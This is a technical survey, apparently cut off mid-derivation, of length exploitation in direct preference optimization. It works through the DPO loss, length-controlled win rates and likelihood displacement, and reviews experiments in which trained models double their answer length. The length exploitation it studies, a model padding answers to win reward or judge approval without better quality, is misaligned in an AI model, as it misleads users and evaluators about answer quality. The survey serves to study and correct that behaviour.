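# Length exploitation in direct preference optimization and the methods that correct for length

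## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and how answer length is measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one answer as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of open models adopted it quickly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) noted that by early 2024, nine of the top ten models on a leading open-model leaderboard had been trained partly with DPO.

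Models trained with DPO often write much longer answers than those in their training data, about twice as long in Park and colleagues' experiments, and the extra text does not always improve the answers. Researchers call this length exploitation. Since 2024 they have proposed corrections that change the loss, the data or the prompt, and nearly all of these start from the standard DPO loss.

### Tokens, fine-tuning and preference pairs

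A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats the process until it picks the token that marks the end of the answer. The length of an answer therefore depends on the model's probabilities, as its wording does.

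Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model π gives to a whole response y after a prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response and y with the subscript "<t" stands for the tokens before position t.

Developers usually begin with a model trained to predict the next token on a very large body of text. They then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training comes next and uses preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). Such pairs are popular partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

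To turn choices into a training signal, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

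Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation depends on this property.

The reward in this formula reflects whatever influenced the labellers' choices. If they lean towards longer answers, a reward fitted to their choices will rise with length. The model is also a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators differ in ways that pairwise labels cannot reveal. The model gives each answer a single score even when some annotators prefer detail and others prefer brevity.

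### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the pairs. It then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward while staying near a reference model π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the starting checkpoint:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

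The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the model move further from π_ref.

Rafailov and colleagues get from this objective to a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation takes five steps.

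1. Write the KL term as an expectation and divide everything by −β. Maximizing the objective is then the same as minimizing, for each prompt,

   $$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

2. Define a new distribution that tilts the reference model towards high-reward responses:

   $$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

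The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity in step 1 equals KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so the minimum is at π = π\*, where the KL term is zero.

3. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

   $$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

4. Insert this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it has the same value for both responses and the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. This makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it exactly.

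5. Put the trainable model π_θ in the place of π\*, and look for the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most likely. That amounts to minimizing

   $$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The quantity h_θ is the log-ratio: the log of a response's probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. Multiplied by β, it is the implicit reward, the score that DPO gives to a response without ever training a reward model. Both log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so the implicit reward is one too:

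$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Nothing in this formula divides the sum by the number of tokens.

The reward margin Δ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a single pair is −log σ(Δ). Suppose β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −60 to −55 and lowers that of the rejected response from −50 to −65. The log-ratios are then +5 and −15, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.5, and Δ is 2. The loss falls from 0.69 before training to 0.13. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, it can also fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability falls more.

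The gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters, has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight σ(−Δ) sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, when the trained and reference models are identical, and falls to 0.12 when Δ reaches 2. If the implicit reward ranks a pair the wrong way round, with Δ at −2, the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The reference model is frozen, so it affects the gradient only through the weight.

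DPO's link to the original KL penalty is looser than its derivation may suggest. Raheja and Pochhi stress that the constraint holds at the optimal solution but that DPO does not enforce it during training. Standard DPO also computes its loss only on the responses in the dataset, without sampling new answers from the model, so the model's own answers can drift to lengths that are rare in the dataset.

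### The common datasets

Four preference datasets recur in work on length.

- Anthropic HH ("Helpful and Harmless") comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses. Labellers picked the more helpful and honest one or, in the harmlessness part, the safer one, according to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7.
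- Reddit TL;DR, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, holds 64,832 human comparisons between short summaries of forum posts. The averages are 37.9 and 35.2 tokens.
- UltraFeedback, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, has 63,967 prompts with four answers each, drawn from a pool of 17 models and scored by GPT-4. Responses average 305 tokens, and DPO users turn the scores into pairs.
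- MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a collection of human comparisons between model answers.

### Win rates and length control

Most papers on DPO report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The judge is usually another language model, and such judges tend to prefer longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in the first DPO paper. On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred DPO to a rival method 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. The researchers adopted the second prompt because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

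AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of 805 instructions that uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced its length-controlled win rate in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and how much longer the answer is than the baseline's. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the model if both answers had been equally long.

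The adjustment changes win rates substantially. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The control is imperfect, since the instructions still had some effect. It also brought the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. On the leaderboard of March 2024, a DPO-trained Mistral model with answers averaging 2,616 characters fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while an older GPT-4 model averaging 1,140 characters rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which closed the 19-point gap between them.

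Arena-Hard v0.1, the other benchmark that the 2024 papers relied on, had no control for length. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built it from 500 difficult user prompts, with an early GPT-4 as the baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible raised its score from 23.2% to 29.9% and lengthened its answers from 328 to 421 tokens. Telling it to be chatty lengthened them to 361 tokens but raised the score only to 23.9%, so the judge was evidently responding to more than the token count. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a study of a DPO variant, still warned that the benchmark might favour long answers.

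*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) later added an option to control for length and formatting in the scoring. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score by nine points without the control and lowered it by about two with the control.

AlpacaEval reports lengths in characters and Arena-Hard in tokens, so their lengths cannot be compared directly. The judges and baselines behind all these figures are models from 2023, far weaker than today's, so the scores are useful for comparing methods within one study but are a poor measure of absolute quality.

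### When a longer answer counts as exploitation

A model exploits length when it earns a higher reward or win rate by writing more, without a matching gain in quality. Longer answers alone are not exploitation. Stiennon and colleagues observed that either a shorter or a longer summary may be better, depending on how a reader weighs concision against coverage. Their largest model trained with RLHF wrote longer summaries than its supervised counterpart, and differences in length explained about a third of its advantage. After they controlled for length, raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, about five points less than without the control.

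A statistical control for length cannot fully separate padding from substance. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that lays out its steps is longer and may be better because of them. A regression on past votes or verdicts cannot show how much of the preference was for the steps and how much was for the length, so a length-controlled win rate may remove credit that a long answer deserved.

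## How summing over tokens ties DPO's implicit reward to length

DPO's implicit reward is a sum of per-token log-ratios, so a 400-token response contributes 400 terms to the loss and a 100-token response contributes 100. Several researchers attribute part of the growth in answer length to this sum. The algebra supports some of their claims, but the effect on the reward depends on whether the log-ratios are positive or negative, which many accounts omit.

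### The margin as two sums

Let ℓ_t(y) be the log-ratio of the single token at position t in a response y, which is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The reward margin is then

$$\Delta=\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\ell_t(y_w)-\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\ell_t(y_l)\Big]$$

The two sums usually run over different numbers of tokens. Let h̄_w and h̄_l be the average log-ratio per token in the chosen and the rejected response. Then

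$$\Delta=\beta\big(|y_w|\,\bar h_w-|y_l|\,\bar h_l\big)$$

Both averages are zero before training, so Δ starts at zero regardless of the lengths. Length affects the margin only after training moves the averages away from zero.

The gradient splits in the same way:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

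Length affects the gradient from the first training step, because a longer response adds more terms to the sum. The reward and the gradient therefore depend on length in different ways, so arguments about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

### Overestimated and underestimated rewards

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, used this decomposition to argue that verbosity comes partly from the algorithm. Earlier work had mostly attributed it to the data, in which chosen responses tend to be longer. If the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, they argue, its extra tokens are likely to produce an "overestimated" reward, and the pair contributes more to the gradient. If the chosen response is shorter, its reward is "underestimated" and the pair contributes less, even when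 the response is better. DPO would then learn mainly from long, plausible answers and neglect short, sound ones. They consider this drawback specific to DPO, because the reward model in RLHF gives each response a single number.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by an average of 0.02 per token. Because the implicit reward sums over tokens, it is 0.1 × 400 × 0.02 = 0.8 if the response has 400 tokens, but only 0.2 if it has 100. If the rejected response has 200 tokens and an average log-ratio of −0.01, its reward is −0.2, so the margin is 1.0 with the long chosen response and 0.4 with the short one.

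The effect on the gradient is less direct. The standard DPO gradient is weighted by βσ(−Δ), which falls as the margin Δ grows. In the example, σ(−Δ) is about 0.27 for the long pair and 0.40 for the short one, so each token of the long response gets less weight. But the long response has four times as many tokens, so σ(−Δ) times the number of chosen tokens is about 108 for the long response and 40 for the short one. One version of Lu and colleagues' paper gives Δ itself as the weight, which would make a larger margin speed up learning.

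These products include only the coefficients, but the actual change in the parameters also depends on how much the gradients of individual tokens reinforce or cancel one another. The advantage of length is also limited, because DPO gives little weight to a pair whose margin is already large. With the same averages, a 2,000-token chosen response would have a margin of 4.2 and a weight of about 0.015, and the product would drop to 30.

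The DPO derivation assigns a reward to the response as a whole. It gives no reason to treat the average per token as the right measure, which the word "overestimated" presupposes. If the true difference in reward between two responses is 1, the ideal model has a margin of 1 whatever their lengths. But a longer response can reach a given reward through smaller changes to each token's probability. With β at 0.1, a reward of 1 requires a total log-ratio of 10, which averages 0.025 per token over 400 tokens and 0.1 per token over 100.

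*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar interpretation in a different way, by developing a loss that compares responses prefix by prefix. Standard DPO is the special case of this loss in which every response has a length of one, however many tokens it contains, so DPO treats a response as one indivisible item.

A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also does not include length. Under the theorem, a DPO step raises a response's likelihood when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the current model implies. But the theorem assumes that a response absent from the data gets no update. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so updating the model on one response changes the likelihood of others too.

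There is some evidence that the summed reward measures more than length. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) tests choosing training pairs by the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair. The researchers selected 10% of the Skywork-Preference dataset this way, trained reward models on the selection and scored them on a standard benchmark. Dividing the rewards by length before computing the gap did not improve the selected data. Selecting the longest 10% of pairs gave substantially worse results than using the reward gap.

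Lu and colleagues tested their argument by drawing two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and training the same 13-billion-parameter model on each. The model averaged 49.7% on five accuracy benchmarks before DPO. It averaged 51.0% after training on the pairs with longer chosen responses, but only 40.6% after training on the pairs with shorter ones. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 37.2% to 6.0%.

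The subsets differ in content as well as length, so the drop alone is weak evidence that length caused it. But when the researchers trained on the same short-chosen pairs with SamPO, their variant of DPO that scores equal numbers of tokens from both responses, the average was 49.7%. The unequal token counts must therefore have caused most of the drop, rather than the answers themselves. But these benchmarks measure accuracy, so the result does not show that the token sum makes models write longer answers.

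### The sign condition

If the chosen response gains one token at the same average log-ratio h̄_w, Δ changes by βh̄_w. A longer chosen response therefore raises the reward if the average is positive and lowers it if the average is negative.

The rejected response's log-ratio is subtracted in the margin, so its length has the opposite effect. Its average log-ratio is usually negative, because DPO pushes its probability down, and extra tokens then increase the margin. In the example, lengthening the rejected response from 200 to 400 tokens at −0.01 per token raises the margin of the 100-token chosen response from 0.4 to 0.6. The sum can thus inflate the margin even when the chosen response is shorter, so identifying inflation requires the signs of both average log-ratios as well as the comparison of lengths that Lu and colleagues make.

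The condition matters because DPO often makes chosen responses less likely. In what researchers call likelihood displacement, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response fall during training while the margin between them grows. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

If the chosen response has an average log-ratio of −0.02 instead of +0.02, its reward is −0.8 at 400 tokens and −0.2 at 100 tokens, so the longer response has the lower reward. With the rejected response still at −0.01 per token, the margins are −0.6 and 0. In practice, the log-probability of the rejected response usually falls further than that of the chosen one. If the rejected response averages −0.05 per token, its reward is −1.0 and the margins are 0.2 and 0.8. DPO then ranks both pairs correctly, and the shorter chosen response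 has the larger margin. The table shows all three cases, with β = 0.1 and a rejected response of 200 tokens.

| Chosen, average log-ratio | Rejected, average log-ratio | Chosen tokens | Margin Δ | Weight σ(−Δ) | Weight × chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | −0.01 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 108 |
| +0.02 | −0.01 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 40 |
| −0.02 | −0.01 | 400 | −0.6 | 0.65 | 258 |
| −0.02 | −0.01 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 50 |
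| −0.02 | −0.05 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 180 |
| −0.02 | −0.05 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 31 |

When the chosen log-ratio is negative, a long chosen response has a smaller margin and therefore a larger weight, which adds to the effect of its extra tokens. Lu and colleagues' claim about the reward fails in these cases, but their claim that long chosen responses contribute more to the gradient holds even more strongly.

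### Why chosen responses lose probability

A single training step shows how a response can become less likely although the loss pushes it up. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x) with respect to the parameters. After a small step of size η on one pair, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

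The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen response. The second comes from lowering the probability of the rejected response, which also lowers that of the chosen response if the two gradients point in similar directions. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and traces several problems of margin-based losses to the inner product g_w · g_l.

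The chosen response loses probability when the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖², which can happen only if g_l is larger than g_w. Both vectors are sums over tokens, so g_l is more likely to be the larger one when the rejected response is long. A short chosen response paired with a long rejected one should therefore run the greatest risk of displacement, which would fit the collapse that Lu and colleagues saw on such pairs. This reasoning covers one small step on one pair, and real training mixes the effects of many.

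Similar responses are likely to have similar gradients. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), displacement occurs because the loss pushes for a wide margin between two answers that mean nearly the same thing, so the model lowers the probability of both and favours answers that are neither chosen nor rejected. It proposes multiplying the rejected response's reward by a factor below one to reduce this conflict. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that if both responses lose probability overall, the lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset.

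Another explanation relies on the KL divergence. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[h_\theta(x,y)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le 0$$

If chosen responses resemble ordinary samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio cannot be positive. Developers come close to meeting this condition when they fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes work that reaches the stronger conclusion that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely.

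The formula doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because chosen responses are the winners of comparisons, not a random sample. If both responses in every pair come from the reference model, the formula fixes only the average over chosen and rejected responses together. The chosen ones can still gain probability if the rejected ones lose more.

Displacement alone does not determine whether answers get longer. The lost probability could go to longer or shorter responses, and no term in the DPO loss controls which. The same 2026 text describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO drains probability from nearly all responses and concentrates it on the one the model already considers most likely, so answers will lengthen if that response is long.

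### The length-sensitivity argument

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offered a different derivation of the length bias. They considered Lu and colleagues' account statistical and wanted a theoretical explanation. Building on an earlier analysis by Feng and colleagues, they treated the loss as a function of two numbers, the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, and differentiated it with respect to each:

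$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen response's probability, divided by the derivative with respect to the rejected response's, has magnitude π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x), so the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely response. Because token probabilities multiply, a response's probability shrinks quickly with length, and the longer response is very probably the less likely one. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO concentrates on making the chosen response more likely when it is longer, and on suppressing the rejected response when that one is longer. Suppressing a long rejected response does not necessarily make the model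 prefer the shorter answer, so long chosen responses would gain probability while short ones would not, and the model would become verbose. They call this length sensitivity.

The derivatives are correct, but they do not describe what happens in training. Suppose both responses have an average log-probability of −1 per token, and the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200. The ratio is then e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. If DPO favoured the chosen response by that factor, the rejected response would have no influence on training.

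An optimizer changes the model's parameters, and the probabilities change as a result. The chain rule links the two:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Multiplying the derivative for the chosen response by this expression gives

$$-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

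The probability cancels for both the chosen and the rejected response, so the two log-probability terms have the same coefficient, βσ(−Δ), with opposite signs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also gives the gradient with one coefficient in front of both terms.

The loss is far more sensitive to a fixed absolute change in a tiny probability than to the same change in a larger one, but a parameter update moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount. These two effects cancel, so the loss depends on the relative change in each probability. A 1% rise in the chosen response's probability affects the loss as much as a 1% fall in the rejected one's.

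Liu and colleagues also present a heat map showing that log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x) varies strongly with the difference in length for Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. This is expected of any language model, because longer texts have lower probabilities. The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which varies similarly with length. They add in an appendix that lower probabilities produce larger derivatives and therefore faster updates on long data, but this argument depends on the same factor that cancels.

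After the cancellation, the longer response still contributes more terms to the gradient, because each log-probability gradient is a sum over tokens. Liu and colleagues' LD-DPO reduces this imbalance by discounting the tokens beyond the shorter response's length. It may therefore work for a different reason than the one its derivation gives.

The same confusion between probabilities and parameters appears elsewhere. *Rethinking DPO* argues that the curvature of the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected response. This is again true of derivatives with respect to probabilities, but the amplification disappears from the parameter gradient. Raheja and Pochhi claim a "gradient asymmetry" for the log-probabilities themselves, in which the derivative for the rejected response is larger when the chosen response is more likely. Differentiating the DPO loss gives −βσ(−Δ) for the chosen log-probability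 and +βσ(−Δ) for the rejected one. These are always equal in size, so the proposition is wrong as written.

### Why authors disagree about the direction of the bias

Published descriptions of DPO's length bias differ on whether the loss favours long answers, favours short ones, or already corrects for length. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a response's log-probability with its log-ratio.

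Without a reference model, a summed log-probability favours short responses. *REFA* (2024) gives a short proof. If the tokens in a response have an average log-probability of −c, a response of n tokens has a probability of about e⁻ⁿᶜ, so the shorter of two equally fluent responses scores higher. A model could raise its score by making good answers very short.

Meng and colleagues start from the same fact, that a summed log-probability favours short responses, but conclude that training on it can make a model write longer ones. When the chosen response is longer, its summed log-probability starts out lower, so the model has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to rank it first. They found that removing the division by length from their own loss, which has no reference model, produced longer and worse answers.

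Summing log-probabilities penalizes longer responses. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) warns that this can bias DPO's loss towards shorter responses. But DPO uses the log-ratio, which removes the penalty by subtracting the reference model's log-probability. If a 400-token response has a log-probability of −400 under both models, its log-ratio is zero, as is that of a 100-token response with −100 under both. The penalty returns only if the average log-ratio turns negative, as it does under likelihood displacement.

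Meng and colleagues hold that the reference model offsets part of the length bias. The algebra supports this, since the subtraction removes the length dependence that both models share, but the changes made by training still add up token by token. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of preference datasets, overstates the correction when it calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized". The objective does not divide by length, and the paper's own training runs used a separate version of the loss that does.

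According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), the log-ratio tends to increase with length, which leads DPO to favour needlessly long responses. The log-ratio increases with length only when its average per token is positive. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, states more cautiously that when two responses differ in length, the gap between their summed rewards partly reflects length rather than quality. This holds whether the average is positive or negative, if "partly reflects" allows length to shrink the gap as well as widen it. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) cites earlier work as holding that long responses receive more gradient updates. More precisely, both responses in a pair contribute to the same update, and the longer one contributes more terms.

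Whether a trained model writes longer answers depends on how likely the end-of-answer token is at each position. A 400-token chosen response contains that token only once. At the other 399 positions, raising the probability of the token that actually follows generally makes stopping less likely. Lowering the probability of a rejected response tends to make stopping more likely at most positions, but less likely at the last one.

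Raheja and Pochhi's claim that the gradient encourages verbosity when chosen responses are systematically longer is plausible for this reason. But the effect depends on the data as well as the loss, so it does not follow from the token sum alone. In a blog post, *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho says students told him that DPO prefers lengthy responses even when chosen and rejected ones do not differ in length. That would point to the algorithm as the cause, but the report is anecdotal and includes no measurements.

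Some measurements do exist. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Park and colleagues that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data like those used in training, but substantially on responses that the trained model writes itself. The sign condition helps to explain the difference. When the trained model picks a token, the expected log-ratio at that position is

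$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)\ge 0$$

The terms are therefore positive on average for the model's own answers, and longer answers tend to have higher reward. The signs are mixed for the responses in the dataset. Standard DPO computes its loss only on the dataset, so the correlation between length and reward in the model's own answers cannot by itself have made them longer.

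Scoring equal numbers of tokens from each response does not always shorten answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that on MultiPref, DPO lengthened answers relative to the reference model by 96 tokens at 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 tokens at 8 billion. SamPO, which scores equal numbers of tokens, produced even longer answers at both sizes, so something other than the difference in token counts must have lengthened them.

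## Experiments on why DPO-trained models write longer answers

DPO may lengthen answers because the labels favour longer responses, or because training amplifies a weak preference for length in the labels. Few experiments vary one of these causes while holding the other fixed, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### A small gap in the data and a large one in the answers

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH and on TL;DR, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones by an average of only 3.9 tokens on HH and 2.7 on TL;DR, while the standard deviation of response length is about 74 tokens on HH and 14 on TL;DR. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and many were far outside the data's usual range. Of the three values of β they tried (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05), smaller ones produced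 longer answers.

On HH with β at 0.1, the DPO-trained model's answers became almost twice as long as the supervised model's within the first 10% of one pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point, while length kept rising over two passes. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write more, which raised its win rate, but failed to learn subtler features of good answers.

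Some amplification follows from the DPO objective itself. Its ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, so a reward difference that barely affects the labels can strongly affect what the model writes. If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, labellers prefer it only 52.5% of the time. Compared with the reference model, the ideal model's odds of writing it rather than the other response are higher by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.5, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.05.

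A rough calculation extends this to length. Suppose the reward rises by a small amount c per token and depends on nothing else. Suppose also that both responses in each pair come independently from the reference model, whose answer lengths have variance s². If G is the average length of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones, then approximately

$$G\approx c\,s^2,\qquad \text{growth in average length}\approx\frac{c\,s^2}{\beta}=\frac{G}{\beta}$$

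With β at 0.1, the ideal model's answers therefore grow by about ten times the length gap in the data. For TL;DR, the average rises by 27 tokens, from about 37 to 64. For HH, the approximation gives an increase of 39 tokens, which is too low because a few HH responses are very long. If HH lengths follow a geometric distribution, which is consistent with their standard deviation being nearly as large as their mean, the same assumptions give an average of about 156 tokens, twice the starting value.

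These figures are close to what Park and colleagues observed, although the match may be partly luck, because real training does not reach the ideal solution and labellers care about more than length. The calculation still shows that a weak preference for longer answers in the labels, divided by a small β, is enough to double the length of answers, even without a flaw in how DPO counts tokens. RLHF has the same ideal solution, so this amplification is not specific to DPO.

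An experiment in *BA-DPO* isolates amplification by using a feature unrelated to quality. The researchers added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured names associated with women by about 1.0 in log-odds, enough to win 73% of otherwise equal comparisons. The starting model used such names half the time, and after DPO it used them at least 96% of the time. The theoretical optimum at β = 0.1 was above 99.99%, so DPO can amplify a preference strongly and still stop well short of the optimum.

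### Why long answers get high implicit rewards

Park and colleagues also examined the implicit reward as a possible cause. It had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance (R² in a linear regression) on answers the trained models wrote. They concluded that DPO exploits length out of distribution, much as a model trained with RLHF exploits a reward model on unfamiliar answers.

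A short derivation, which their paper does not contain, shows that much of this correlation could arise without any preference for length. Let p_θ(n|x) be the probability that the trained model's answer to prompt x has n tokens, and p_ref(n|x) the same probability for the reference model. The probability of a response is the probability of its length times the probability of its text given that length. The average log-ratio of the trained model's own n-token answers is therefore

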